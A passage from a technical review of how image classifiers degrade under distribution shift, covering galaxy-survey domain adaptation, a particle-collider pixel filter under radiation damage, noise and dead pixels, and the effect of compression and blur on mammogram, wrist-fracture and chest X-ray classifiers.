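Adaptation recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy that the ordinary network lost between the surveys. But the equivariant network did better on the DESI images without adaptation than the ordinary network did with it. Network design therefore mattered at least as much as adaptation, and the equivariant network with adaptation did best.

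In the same study, MMD raised the ordinary network's accuracy on noisy pictures of handwritten digits only from 68.3 to 68.9 per cent, while SIDDA raised it to 76.2. This version of MMD used a single width of 0.05, which was probably far too narrow for the distances between the embeddings, so the result is weak evidence about the version with several widths in *DeepAdversaries*. SIDDA did poorly when the two kinds of image had less in common. For the equivariant network trained with labelled photographs of landscapes, it raised accuracy on radar images only from 45.3 to 48.1 per cent.

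Moving from simulated galaxies to real ones is harder than moving between surveys. In *From Simulations to Surveys*, Brauer, Dash and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 3,232 simulated galaxies and tested them on 6,416 real ones from SDSS. Adaptation raised accuracy from 46.8 to 87.3 per cent. But most of the real galaxies are spirals, so a network can reach high accuracy while failing on the rarer classes. The macro-F1 score, which weights each class equally and reflects both missed and false detections, rose from 0.298 to only 0.626. The unadapted network was unstable and stopped training early, which makes the gain look larger. The 87.3 per cent is also the highest accuracy reached during training, and an astronomer with no labels for the new survey could not have known when to stop. Brauer and colleagues call the work preliminary.

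Two other studies matched the embeddings without improving the results. *Euclid* (2025) describes a search for close pairs of active galactic nuclei, the bright centres of galaxies with feeding black holes, in images from the Euclid space telescope. Adversarial adaptation made the network represent simulated and real images similarly, but it did not reduce the number of false detections. In *The Importance of Being Adaptable* (2025), adaptation brought galaxy clusters from two different simulations into the same latent space, but the network still estimated their masses less accurately than a simple formula based on their X-ray emission. To show that adaptation has worked, a team therefore needs a labelled sample from the new survey as well as well-matched embeddings.

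Such a sample can also help with training. *LenNet* (2026) studied networks that look for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. It found that training on simulations alone gave unsatisfactory results on real images, and it calls further training on labelled real images indispensable. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). From simulations to sky* (2025) also added real lenses to the training set and left adaptation without labels for future work.

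López-Cano, Abramo and colleagues (2026), in *J-PAS*, compared three ways to train a classifier. Their networks classified stars, galaxies and quasars from brightness measurements through 55 filters, not from images. A network trained only on simulated measurements had a macro-F1 score of 0.73 on real ones. A network trained only on a much smaller labelled set of real measurements scored 0.79, and one that combined the two sets through domain adaptation scored 0.82.

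Astronomers can also make images more alike before the network receives them. Thuruthipilly, Lisiecki and colleagues (2026), in *From DES to KiDS*, trained three networks to find very faint galaxies in the Dark Energy Survey (DES) and applied them, without retraining, to the Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS), which used another telescope. They converted every pixel to the same unit of brightness per area of sky and resized all the images to a common scale. Of 1,679 known faint galaxies that passed an initial selection in KiDS, the networks found 95.1 per cent, close to the 97.1 per cent they found in DES test images.

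The two surveys have similar depth and blur, which made the task easier. The figure does not include false detections, and the initial selection had already lost a quarter of the known galaxies, far more than the networks missed. Still, this simple conversion left little room for a more elaborate method to do better.

For simulated training images, the equivalent step is to add real noise. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). First Euclid statistical study of galaxy mergers* (2025) placed simulated galaxies into cutouts of real Euclid images of the sky, so the training images contained the telescope's background and any artefacts in it.

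Nobody can yet repeat the *DeepAdversaries* noise test on the Rubin images it was meant to imitate. Rubin's survey began in early 2026, and *Neural Posterior Estimation for Tomographic Weak Lensing Mass Mapping* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected date of its first data release. Ten-year images of the same galaxies will not exist until about 2036.

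## Faulty and ageing detector pixels in a particle-track filter

Rubin's software repairs faulty pixels before a network classifies the image, but a classifier built into a detector has to work with the raw readings. The *Smartpixels* project aims to put such a classifier inside a particle collider, on the readout chip bonded to each pixel sensor. Every 25 billionths of a second, a small neural network would decide whether the charge in a group of pixels came from a particle worth recording, and any data it rejected would be lost.

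*Robustness of the smartpixels classifier for different simulated sensor geometries* (Shekar, Weiss et al., 2025) tests how radiation damage, noise and a dead pixel affect this network. The sensors were all simulated and the network is not convolutional, so the results don't apply directly to the networks that classify galaxies or X-rays.

### What the filter receives and decides

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN collides bunches of protons up to 40 million times a second. In *Smart pixel sensors*, Yoo, Dickinson and colleagues (2023) estimate that its pixel detectors, the layers nearest the collisions, produce petabytes of data a second, more than the experiments can read out. The experiments therefore use their other detectors to select fewer than a million collisions a second, and lose any collision that stands out only in the pixel data. Most particles from the collisions have low momentum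 and are of little scientific interest, so discarding their signals on the sensor would free readout capacity for the rest.

A charged particle that crosses a sensor leaves charge in several neighbouring pixels, called a cluster. A magnetic field bends the particle's path before it reaches the sensor, and the lower its momentum at right angles to the beam (measured in GeV), the tighter the curve. A low-momentum particle therefore crosses the sensor at a different angle from a high-momentum one and leaves a slightly different pattern of charge. For example, in a sensor 100 micrometres thick with pixels 12.5 micrometres wide, tilting the path by 7 degrees from the perpendicular adds about one row of pixels to the cluster, ignoring the sideways drift of the charge in the field.

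The simulation records the charge in a window of 21 by 13 pixels around each cluster. Bending changes the pattern almost entirely along the 13-pixel side, so the filter adds the charge across the 21 pixels of each row and keeps only the 13 sums. Its other input is the cluster's position on the sensor, because particles of the same momentum leave different patterns at the middle and the edges of a flat sensor. Each of 128 units then computes a weighted sum of all 14 inputs, whereas units in a convolutional network each cover a small neighbourhood. Three outputs combine the results into scores.

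The three outputs stand for low-momentum positive particles, low-momentum negative particles, and high-momentum particles of either charge. The low-momentum particles need two classes because opposite charges curve in opposite directions. In training, the boundary between low and high momentum is usually 0.2 GeV.

Two measures describe how well the filter works:

- *Signal efficiency* is the share of clusters from particles above 2 GeV that the network classifies as high-momentum.
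- *Data reduction* is the share of all clusters that it classifies as low-momentum, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 clusters come from particles above 2 GeV, and the filter discards 300 clusters, including 8 of those 100. Its signal efficiency is 92 per cent, because it keeps 92 of the 100, and its data reduction is 30 per cent, because it discards 300 of the 1,000. The results for the sensor planned for CMS, one of the collider's main experiments, are similar (91.9 and 29.7 per cent). Both measures are needed, because a filter that discarded every cluster would have a data reduction of 100 per cent but a signal efficiency of zero.

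The data reduction is modest partly because the filter is trained to keep particles between 0.2 and 2 GeV. The figure also does not account for clusters that physicists cannot match to a track, which made up about 60 per cent of the clusters in CMS's innermost layer in one 2022 run. Yoo and colleagues added an approximate simulation of these clusters and estimated that the filter would cut data volume by 54 to 75 per cent.

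### Radiation damage and retraining

Radiation damage makes the silicon trap some of the charge on its way to the pixels. This changes the shape of every cluster, so it is more like the distribution shift between two sky surveys than a random fault. Shekar and colleagues simulated sensors after two radiation doses. The larger was equivalent to about 10¹⁶ neutrons per square centimetre, which is typical of the collider's planned high-luminosity upgrade.

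When the network kept the weights it had learned on undamaged sensors, signal efficiency fell by about 30 to 60 percentage points. A filter that started at 90 per cent and lost 60 points would discard seven in ten of the tracks it should keep. Physicists could easily miss this if they watched only the data rate, because rejecting good tracks also reduces the data. To detect it, they would need to record some clusters without filtering them.

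Retraining recovered most of the loss. Shekar and colleagues trained new weights on simulated clusters from damaged sensors. After retraining, signal efficiency for the standard sensor stayed within 7 percentage points of its original value, and data reduction stayed within 2 points, even at the larger dose. The chip's circuits are fixed, but its designers made the weights reprogrammable, so operators could load new weights as the detector ages.

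However, the training and test clusters came from the same simulation, and a real sensor would match it less well. Grolleron, Plard and colleagues (2026) show in *Deep Learning for Cherenkov Astronomy* how much such a mismatch can matter. They trained convolutional networks on simulated images from a gamma-ray telescope, whose camera records the brief flash of light that a gamma ray causes in the atmosphere. They then applied the networks to about six hours of real observations of the Crab Nebula.

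On the real data, a network trained on full images did no better than one trained on images stripped of all but the clearest signal, although earlier simulations had suggested that networks do best when they receive every pixel. The team attributes this to the mostly noisy pixels that make up most of the image, which the simulation reproduces poorly. The best network received images from which software had removed only the pixels likely to contain little or no signal. The smartpixels filter may need a similar compromise, and its retraining results are best read as an upper limit until someone tests a chip with a real, irradiated sensor.

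### Electronic noise

Shekar and colleagues modelled the noise in each pixel as a random error with standard deviation

σ = √(*Q*(base)² + *Q*(th)² + ENC²)

*Q*(base) is the fluctuation of the amplifier's resting level, and *Q*(th) is the variation between pixels in the charge needed to trigger a reading. ENC, the equivalent noise charge, is the remaining electronic noise, measured in electrons.

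The values came from circuit simulations, but Parpillon, Badea and colleagues have since measured two of them on a real chip (*Characterization of a 28 nm smartpixels ASIC With On-Chip ML*, 2025).

| Source of noise | Circuit simulation | Real chip |
|---|---|---|
| Resting level, *Q*(base) | 12 electrons | 12 assumed |
| Threshold variation, *Q*(th) | 50 to 60 | 78 |
| Equivalent noise charge, ENC | 55 | 55 |
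| Total, σ | 75 to 82 | 96 |

The strongest noise tested on the standard sensor was 100 electrons, which is well above the simulated total but close to the total for the real chip. The comparison is rough because the chip was at room temperature with no sensor attached, while the simulation assumed −40 °C and a typical sensor.

With the original weights, performance dropped considerably as the noise increased. After retraining on noisy clusters, the network's signal efficiency at 100 electrons was within 3 percentage points of the noiseless result, and its data reduction was within 6 points. Given the measurements on the real chip, training with noise looks necessary from the first day of operation.

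Noise of 100 electrons per pixel is small compared with pixel charges that often exceed 1,000, but it grows when the pixels in a row are summed. If all 21 pixels in a row have independent errors of 100 electrons, their sum has an error of 100 × √21, or about 460 electrons. Even a row that the particle never touched then appears to contain charge, which blurs the ends of the cluster.

Ignoring any pixel below a threshold prevents most of this. With 80 electrons of noise and a threshold of 400 electrons, an empty pixel registers only if it fluctuates upward by five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million readings. The threshold also removes some real charge, but a retrained network lost less than 5 percentage points even with a threshold of 1,500 electrons.

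Damage and noise will occur together. When Shekar and colleagues retrained the network on heavily irradiated sensors with 90 electrons of noise, signal efficiency stayed within 10 percentage points of its value for a clean, undamaged sensor, and data reduction stayed within 9.

### One dead pixel

The team trained a network on clusters with 80 electrons of noise, a threshold of 400 electrons and no faulty pixels. To test the effect of a defect, they then set one pixel of the window to zero and repeated the test at different positions. Performance stayed within 1 per cent of normal without retraining.

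This effect is far milder than that of the one-pixel attack on small photographs, and the design of the test explains much of the difference. Nobody searched for the most damaging position or value. The fault could only remove charge, so it had no effect where the particle had left none, and much of the window was empty because all the simulated particles crossed the central 3 by 3 pixels.

Adding up the charge in each row limits the damage further. A dead pixel changes one of the 13 sums, and only by the charge it would have collected. In a convolutional network, the same pixel would enter many sums, and the network could respond to the sharp edges of the hole it leaves. The smartpixels network does not receive the two-dimensional pattern, so it cannot detect a hole as such.

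The test has limits too. The team assumed that fewer than 1 per cent of pixels would be defective and took this to mean about one per 273-pixel window. One faulty pixel is 0.37 per cent of a window, and a 1 per cent defect rate would mean 2.7 on average. Signal efficiency can also stay stable while individual classifications change, if flips in opposite directions cancel out.

### Why a pixel stuck at a high value could be worse

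A pixel that always reads high adds charge where there was none. On the chip, each pixel reports its charge as a code from 0 to 3, where 0 means fewer than 400 electrons and 3 means more than 2,400. Suppose a particle leaves codes of 1, 3 and 2 in three neighbouring rows, so the row sums are

0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 2, 0, 0

If the pixel that should have read 3 is dead, the sums become 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0. If instead a pixel in the row just before the cluster is stuck at 3, they become 0, 0, 3, 1, 3, 2, 0, 0, and the cluster looks longer. If the stuck pixel is one row further away, they become 0, 3, 0, 1, 3, 2, 0, 0, and the cluster looks like two clusters.

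The two-bit code caps the error at 3 whether a pixel is dead or stuck, so the two faults differ mainly in how often they matter. The chip sums a fixed block of 256 pixels. If each cluster covered four pixels and could land anywhere in the block, a dead pixel would affect about 1.6 per cent of clusters, while a stuck pixel would alter the sums for all of them. Shekar and colleagues tested dead pixels but not stuck ones. They expect operators to mask defective pixels by forcing them to zero, which makes a stuck pixel behave like a dead one. The risk from a stuck pixel is therefore greatest before operators mask it.

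### Types of defective pixel

Besides hot pixels, whose false signal grows with exposure time, detectors have dead pixels, which do not respond to light, and flickering pixels, which give different readings for the same light. Calibration may miss a flickering pixel if its readings are steady on the night of the test.

Pixels that seem stuck at a high value are usually hot pixels with a large constant offset, according to *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025). In two of the studies it reviews, 78 and 56 per cent of hot pixels had such an offset, and several studies found no completely stuck pixels. Unlike a stuck pixel, a hot pixel may saturate in a long exposure and still give a usable reading in a short one. Raising the camera's amplification increases the false signal.

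Gallon and colleagues explain that a readout fault can remove only rows or only columns of pixels in some CCDs, depending on how they move the charge, but can remove either in CMOS sensors. They also cite evidence that defects occur close together more often than chance predicts. On OSIRIS-REx, a spacecraft that visited an asteroid, engineers found that more than three broken pixels in a small area could make the software misdetect objects on the surface. A test with a single dead pixel does not cover such groups.

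### How many pixels are defective

Published rates of defective pixels differ by a factor of about 2,000. *Hector Galaxy Survey* (Oh, Gunawardhana and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of bad pixels on four CCDs that record galaxy spectra. *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (Lizzana, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) covers a 45-million-pixel sensor intended for space telescopes. The table converts their rates into the average number of defects in a 100-by-100-pixel image before any masking.

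| Detector | Defective pixels | Share of all pixels | Average per 100 × 100 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hector CCD 1 | 2,398 | 0.028% | 2.8 |
| Hector CCD 2 | 14,339 | 0.169% | 17 |
| Hector CCD 3 | 4,095 | 0.024% | 2.4 |
| Hector CCD 4 | 8,208 | 0.048% | 4.8 |
| GIGAPYX-4600, statistical outliers | 37 | 0.00008% | 0.008 |
| GIGAPYX-4600, limits for a space mission | 6,471 | 0.014% | 1.4 |

At the lowest rate, only about one image in 120 would contain a defect. But the two GIGAPYX rows describe the same sensor, and the broader definition of a defect gives a count 175 times as high. The count of 37 covers pixels whose noise, gain or response to light differs markedly from the rest. For the higher count, Lizzana and colleagues also included pixels whose dark current, or its variation, would be too high for a planned space mission. They note that these defects matter less after software subtracts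 the dark current, so a classifier that receives calibrated images might still perform well with many of these pixels.

Averages can also mislead when defects form lines. On Hector's CCD 2, about 95 per cent of the pixels in three columns near one edge were bad, so the team masked the columns entirely. If the chip's defect count includes all 12,288 pixels in those columns (4,096 in each), they make up 86 per cent of the total. The average would then be 17 defective pixels per 100-by-100 image, but an image cut from that edge would contain at least 300 and one from elsewhere on the chip only two or three.

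The Hector team found the defects by comparing evenly lit exposures of different lengths, taken on different nights. They flagged pixels that were consistently more than three standard deviations from the expected brightness. Requiring consistency keeps cosmic rays out of the mask, but it could miss a pixel that flickers only occasionally.

### Masking and filling in

The Hector software replaces each flagged value with "not a number", and later steps leave it out. An ordinary neural network can't skip a pixel this way, because any sum that includes "not a number" is also "not a number". Someone has to choose a replacement value, which can affect the network's output more than the defect would.

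In *Investigations of the Systematic Uncertainties in Convolutional Neural Network Based Analysis*, Parsons, Mitchell and Ohm (2022) measured the effect of missing pixels using a simplified simulation of nine gamma-ray telescopes. Their network combined convolutional layers with recurrent ones, which process the telescopes' images in sequence. It had to separate gamma rays from protons, which cause similar flashes and are at least 10,000 times as common. Pixels in these cameras may fail, or shut down to protect themselves when a bright star is in view, so the pattern of missing pixels changes with where the telescope is pointing.

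When a random 5 per cent of the pixels were set to zero, the share of gamma rays that the network accepted fell by about 20 per cent. Replacing each missing pixel with the average of its four neighbours changed the share by only a few per cent. The researchers did not retrain the network in either case.

The zeros probably do harm because they make the image look irregular. Proton showers tend to be patchier than gamma-ray showers, so a smooth gamma-ray image with holes in it may look like a proton image. Replacing each zero with the average of its neighbours restores the smoothness. This would work less well for a block of missing pixels, where the inner pixels have no working neighbours, or for a star only one pixel wide.

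Losing 5 per cent of pixels is severe, about 30 times the rate on Hector's worst CCD. Parsons and colleagues consider a loss of more than a few per cent very unusual for the next generation of telescopes. Their result is therefore compatible with the mild effect of one dead pixel on the smartpixels filter. It also shows that zero is a poor default value for missing pixels in a convolutional classifier's input when a better estimate is available.

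When missing pixels are difficult to fill in, a network can instead be trained on images that lack them. Abratenko, Abrego-Martinez and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Enhanced Ionization Charge Identification in the Short-Baseline Neutrino Program Neutrino Detectors*, using detectors that record charge with long wires. Plotting each wire's signal over time gives an image in which a dead wire is a blank line. A convolutional network labels each pixel as signal or noise.

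In a simulated example, a network trained without dead wires reported false signals in the blank region. Another network, trained on images with bands of wires blanked out at random positions, typically about ten wires wide, learned to ignore the gap. Even without this training, the errors stayed close to the dead wires. That is reassuring for a network that labels pixels separately, but a network that gives the whole image one label cannot confine an error to one region.

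The same networks needed no special training to cope with other changes. On one plane of wires, raising the noise by 20 per cent lowered the traditional method's score by 7 per cent but did not affect the network's. The smartpixels filter did the opposite, tolerating a dead pixel but needing retraining for noise. One reason may be that the neutrino network receives the full two-dimensional image and information about which signals coincide on other planes of wires. It can use the shape of a track to tell signal from noise, whereas the smartpixels filter has only 13 sums and a position.

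Training with random gaps prepares a network for faults in unknown places, but if the faults are known and permanent, a team can train on their exact pattern. *Reconstruction of overlapping electromagnetic showers in calorimeters using Transformers* (2026) did this for a detector that measures particle energies with a grid of crystals. In both training and testing, 1 per cent of the crystals and one 5-by-5 block were dead, and a transformer used the working crystals nearby to partly make up for the missing energy. The task was to estimate energies rather than classify, and the test did not include crystals that failed after training.

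## Compressed and blurred X-ray images

Compression and blur change nearly all of an image, unlike a dead pixel, which damages it in one place. They mainly remove fine detail, which matters in medicine because the only sign of injury or disease on an X-ray may be a hairline fracture or a few specks of calcium.

Hospitals compress X-rays to save storage and send them over slow connections. For mammograms (breast X-rays), radiological societies in the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada recommend lossy compression ratios of 15, 20 and 25 respectively. A ratio of 15 means the compressed file is a fifteenth of the original size. The US Food and Drug Administration requires lossless compression for archived mammograms, as Koc, Arnavut and Kocak (2025) note in *Irreversible Compression of Medical Images with a Rigorous Error Bound*. Most research behind such limits tested human readers, but a neural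 network may depend on different details.

### Mammograms compressed up to 11,000 times

Jo, Choi and colleagues (2021) believed that *Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification* was the first study of how compression affects neural networks in radiology. They used mammograms from 9,111 people at Korea's National Cancer Center, about 1,750 of whom had cancer. They compressed each image with JPEG 2000 at ten ratios from 15 to 11,000. At a ratio of 5,000, the largest images shrink from 27 megabytes to about 5 kilobytes.

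After decoding the images, the team reduced each one to 30 per cent of its size, cropped it and joined the two views of each breast into one picture. A small network with three convolutional layers then classified the picture as malignant or not. In the main experiment, the team trained and tested each network on images with the same compression ratio. In another, they tested each network on images compressed at the other ratios.

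The study measures performance in two ways. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen case with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen case without cancer, so guessing gives 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises what share of the cases the network flags have cancer, as the threshold is lowered to detect more cancers. Guessing gives about 0.19, the share of cases in the study with cancer. The table shows both measures, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

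| Ratio of test images | AUROC, trained at same ratio | AUPRC, trained at same ratio | AUROC, trained uncompressed | AUPRC, trained uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) | 0.75 (0.70–0.78) | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) | 0.75 (0.70–0.78) |
| 15, 20, 25, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 | 0.86 to 0.88 (all within 0.84–0.90) | 0.74 to 0.76 (all within 0.68–0.79) | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) | 0.75 (0.70–0.78) |
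| 5,000 | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) | 0.75 (0.70–0.78) | 0.84 (0.82–0.87) | 0.68 (0.63–0.72) |
| 10,000 | 0.81 (0.78–0.83) | 0.52 (0.46–0.57) | 0.73 (0.69–0.76) | 0.40 (0.35–0.46) |
| 11,000 | 0.78 (0.75–0.81) | 0.46 (0.40–0.51) | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) | 0.38 (0.33–0.43) |

With matched training, performance starts to fall between compression ratios of 5,000 and 10,000. A ResNet18 that the team had pre-trained on ImageNet followed the same pattern at a lower level, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 up to a ratio of 5,000 and 0.73 at 10,000. It scored 0.84 at a ratio of 15 but only 0.80 on uncompressed images. Compression probably didn't help that much, so the gap more likely reflects variation between training runs. The experiment could therefore easily miss a small loss in performance.

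The resizing step probably explains much of the tolerance. If "30 per cent" refers to width and height, each pixel that reached the network represented about 11 original pixels, so the finest detail was lost even without JPEG 2000 compression. Mammograms also contain large black areas that compress to almost nothing, so a high compression ratio overstates the loss of detail in the breast itself. The choice of patients may have helped too. The cancer-free group included only people with the same radiological score at two screenings at least a year apart, which would exclude many ambiguous cases.

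The ratio of 5,000 comes from an older, small network tested on shrunken images, so it is not a safe limit for hospitals. Newer networks use finer detail. In *Optimizing Breast Cancer Detection in Mammograms* (2025), the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.851 on images of 1,152 by 892 pixels but 0.812 at half that width and height. In one example from *Impact of Input Resolution in Mammographic Mass Detection* (2026), only one of nine models found both of two small, adjacent masses at 512 by 416 pixels, compared with seven at 1,600 by 1,280. Networks that depend on such detail will probably lose accuracy at compression ratios far below 5,000.

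### Compressing the training images too

Compression can lower accuracy by discarding information and by making the test images unlike those the network learned from. Training on compressed images can fix the mismatch but cannot restore the lost information. At a compression ratio of 10,000, the AUROC fell by 0.14 for the network trained on uncompressed mammograms and by 0.06 for the one trained on mammograms compressed at that ratio. Mismatch therefore accounts for roughly 0.08 of the 0.14 drop.

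The effect of a mismatch between training and test images depends on its direction. The network trained at 10,000 had an AUPRC of 0.52 on images like its training set but 0.66 on uncompressed ones. It had learned to recognise coarse patterns, which are clearer in sharp images. It still did worse than the network trained on uncompressed images, which scored 0.75, because it had never learned to use fine detail.

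Training at a compression ratio of 5,000 was a better compromise. That network did as well as the others on uncompressed mammograms, within the margin of error. On mammograms compressed at a ratio of 10,000, it had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the network trained without compression. Jo and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of ratios up to 11,000, which improved performance on the most heavily compressed images. Training on a mixture would suit a network used by several hospitals with different storage rules.

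The review *Using Compressed JPEG and JPEG2000 Medical Images in Deep Learning* (2024) points out that a network trained on compressed images may learn the compression errors themselves and then fail on images without them. This is most likely when the classes come from different sources. For example, if most images of sick patients come from a hospital that compresses heavily, block edges predict sickness in the training data.

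Hung, da Silva and colleagues (2026) tested a chest X-ray classifier in *Image Downsizing and Compression Impacts on AI-based Medical Image Classification*. The network sorts images into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19, and it classified 93.63 per cent of the original test images correctly. When the team compressed only the test images, with JPEG at an average ratio of about 28, the network tended to misclassify them as COVID-19. The training data combined a COVID-19 collection from public repositories with a separate pneumonia dataset. If the COVID-19 images had lower quality to begin with, the network could have learned to treat compression errors as a sign of the disease, though the study did not test this explanation.

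The team avoided most of the loss by shrinking the images to 256 by 256 pixels, the size the network uses, before compressing them. Accuracy then stayed close to the original at compression ratios of about 39 with JPEG and 46 with JPEG 2000. Shrinking an image from 1,024 pixels across to 256 cuts the number of pixels by a factor of 16, so JPEG has to reduce the file only by a further factor of about 2.4 to reach 39. The disadvantage is that a later network that takes larger images cannot use the discarded pixels.

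### What peak signal-to-noise ratio measures

Compression ratios are a poor measure of damage because some images compress more easily than others. Researchers often report the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) instead, which compares the altered image with the original pixel by pixel. To calculate it, they square the error in every pixel, average the squares and take the square root. The result is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), and

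PSNR = 20 log₁₀(MAX / RMSE)

in decibels (dB), where MAX is the largest value a pixel can have. A higher PSNR means a smaller error, and identical images have an infinite PSNR.

For an 8-bit image, MAX is 255. An RMSE of 1 grey level gives a PSNR of 20 log₁₀(255), or 48 dB, and an RMSE of 4.5 levels gives 20 log₁₀(56.7), or 35 dB. Doubling the RMSE lowers the PSNR by 6 dB.

Studies that use different values of MAX can be hard to compare. Jo and colleagues used 65,535, the largest 16-bit value, and reported 64 dB for part of a mammogram compressed by a factor of 1,000. That corresponds to an RMSE of about 41 units. If the original pixel values used only 12 bits, with a maximum of 4,095, the same error would give 40 dB.

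PSNR is the L2 norm of the perturbation on a different scale, so it also does not depend on the position or direction of the error. Making every pixel 10 grey levels brighter gives a PSNR of only 28 dB, although every edge stays as sharp as before.

### Wrist fractures under blur, noise and JPEG

Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, tested how closely PSNR tracks a network's accuracy. They used EfficientNetB1, a convolutional network, to classify fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone whose fractures are easy to miss. A separate program finds the bone in the radiograph and crops the image around it, and the network receives the crop at 240 by 240 pixels.

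The team trained the classifier on 5,286 radiographs and tested it on 640 others, 46 per cent of which showed a fracture. They altered only the test images, so all the results are for mismatched training and test conditions. The table gives a selection of the results, grouped by PSNR. The numbers of missed fractures and false alarms are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall in the paper.

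| Change to the test images | PSNR | Accuracy | Missed fractures (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| JPEG, strength 30 | 40.8 dB | 89.2% | 46 | 23 |
| Gaussian blur, width 1.5 pixels | 40.0 dB | 80.8% | 22 | 101 |
| Grey noise, 3 levels | 38.5 dB | 86.9% | 36 | 48 |
| JPEG, strength 70 | 36.7 dB | 86.1% | 54 | 35 |
| Grey noise, 4 levels | 36.1 dB | 84.2% | 36 | 65 |
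| Gaussian blur, width 2.5 pixels | 35.5 dB | 72.5% | 41 | 135 |
| JPEG, strength 90 | 32.6 dB | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
| Grey noise, 6 levels | 32.6 dB | 77.3% | 35 | 110 |

At the same PSNR, blur reduced accuracy more than the other changes Lin and colleagues compared. They estimate that the reduction was 5 to 12 per cent greater between 35 and 50 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns as well as brightness, did not account for the difference either. Blur with a width of 2.5 pixels and noise of 4 levels had almost the same SSIM (0.88 and 0.89), but their accuracies differed by 12 percentage points.

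A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a crack is one pixel wide and 20 grey levels darker than the bone around it. A Gaussian blur with a width of 1.5 pixels spreads the crack over its neighbours, so its centre is only about 5 levels darker. The smooth bone on either side hardly changes, which keeps the average error low and the PSNR high. Random noise with a PSNR of 40 dB changes each pixel by about 2.6 levels, so the crack remains about 20 levels darker than the bone and still stands out.

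Blur mostly caused false alarms, rather than the missed fractures one would expect from this calculation. At a blur width of 1.5 pixels, the network missed 22 fractures, four fewer than on clean images, while false alarms rose from 25 to 101. Healthy bone also has fine detail, such as a sharp, unbroken outline, and the network may need it to rule out a fracture. Training on blurred radiographs would show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from missing detail and how much from the lack of blurred images in the original training.

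Large pixel changes can also leave accuracy fairly high. Lin and colleagues applied a contrast enhancement that radiologists use to make X-rays easier to read. At the second of five settings, the PSNR was 21 dB, but accuracy was 82.5 per cent, higher than under a blur with a PSNR of 40 dB. The strongest setting cut false alarms to 11 but made the network miss 136 of the 295 fractures.

When the team combined 29 of their altered test sets and sorted the images into 25 groups by SSIM, average accuracy rose almost linearly with both SSIM and PSNR. But each group mixed blur, noise and compression, and the team had left out contrast enhancement. So although worse images generally give worse results, a hospital can't use this correlation to predict the effect of one particular fault from its PSNR.

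The noise results may exaggerate the effect of an underexposed X-ray, because the team added the noise after resizing, whereas noise from a detector partly averages out when software shrinks the image. *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) simulated chest X-rays at lower radiation doses, which makes them noisier. The networks' AUROC changed by less than 0.005 on average and never by more than 0.014. The change was probably also small because chest diseases often cover a larger area than a wrist fracture.

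The paper on wrist fractures gives conflicting accuracy figures for JPEG compression. According to the text, accuracy was still above 81 per cent when files were 90 per cent smaller, and 90 per cent when they were 70 per cent smaller. But the results table lists 76.6 per cent accuracy at a compression strength of 90 and 86.1 per cent at 70. The table's figures are more reliable, since they agree with the precision and recall beside them. Compression strength is a software setting, not the percentage by which the file shrinks. Because the team compressed small crops, the results don't show how compressing a hospital's full-size radiographs would affect accuracy.

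### Missed disease behind a small average loss

With JPEG at strength 30, the wrist classifier missed 46 fractures instead of 26, but its accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points, partly because false alarms also fell slightly. At strength 90, it missed no more fractures than on clean images but raised five times as many false alarms. The team kept the threshold for reporting a fracture at 0.5 throughout. Lowering it for moderately compressed images might catch some of the missed fractures but also raise more false alarms.

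Jo and colleagues did not report missed cancers at a fixed threshold or performance by tumour size. They recorded the stage of each cancer, and 1,083 were at T1, the stage for the smallest invasive tumours. Results for these alone would have shown whether compression affects small cancers first. For the one cancer the paper illustrates, networks trained and tested at the same compression ratio gave a probability of malignancy of 100 per cent without compression, 96 per cent at a ratio of 5,000 and 33 per cent at 11,000.

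In *Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate*, Kohzai, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) measured missed lesions directly. They ran commercial software on chest X-rays of 335 patients who had surgery to remove a lung nodule, a small rounded growth. They compressed the X-rays with a wavelet method and did not retrain the software.

| Compression ratio | Nodules found (95% interval) | Malignant nodules found (of 300) | Benign nodules found (of 35) |
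|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 188, or 56.1% (50.8–61.3%) | 167 | 21 |
| 10 | 184, or 54.9% (49.6–60.2%) | 165 | 19 |
| 50 | 175, or 52.2% (46.9–57.5%) | 154 | 21 |

The loss was statistically significant at a compression ratio of 50 but not at 10. The confidence intervals overlap because they account for uncertainty from the choice of patients, whereas the significance test compares results for the same patients. The software found 13 fewer cancers, a fall of 4 percentage points. The false-positive rate also fell, from 13 to 10 per cent, so compression seems to have made the software less likely to report anything.

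The study found that small or faint nodules were harder to detect at every compression ratio, but it does not give the sizes of the nodules that the software missed only after compression. Ground-glass nodules, the faintest type, accounted for little of the loss, since the software found only 8 of 46 without compression and 7 at a ratio of 50.

Performance can also stay the same while many individual diagnoses change. In *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, Bertrand and Cardei (2026) passed 520 crops of breast lesions through neural networks that encode an image and rebuild it almost perfectly. With one of these networks, accuracy at telling benign from malignant lesions did not change, but about 70 predictions flipped. Since there were only two classes, about 35 flips must have corrected a mistake and about 35 introduced one.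 These networks are not standard compressors, and they also received each lesion's label, which might have made the rebuilt images easier to classify.

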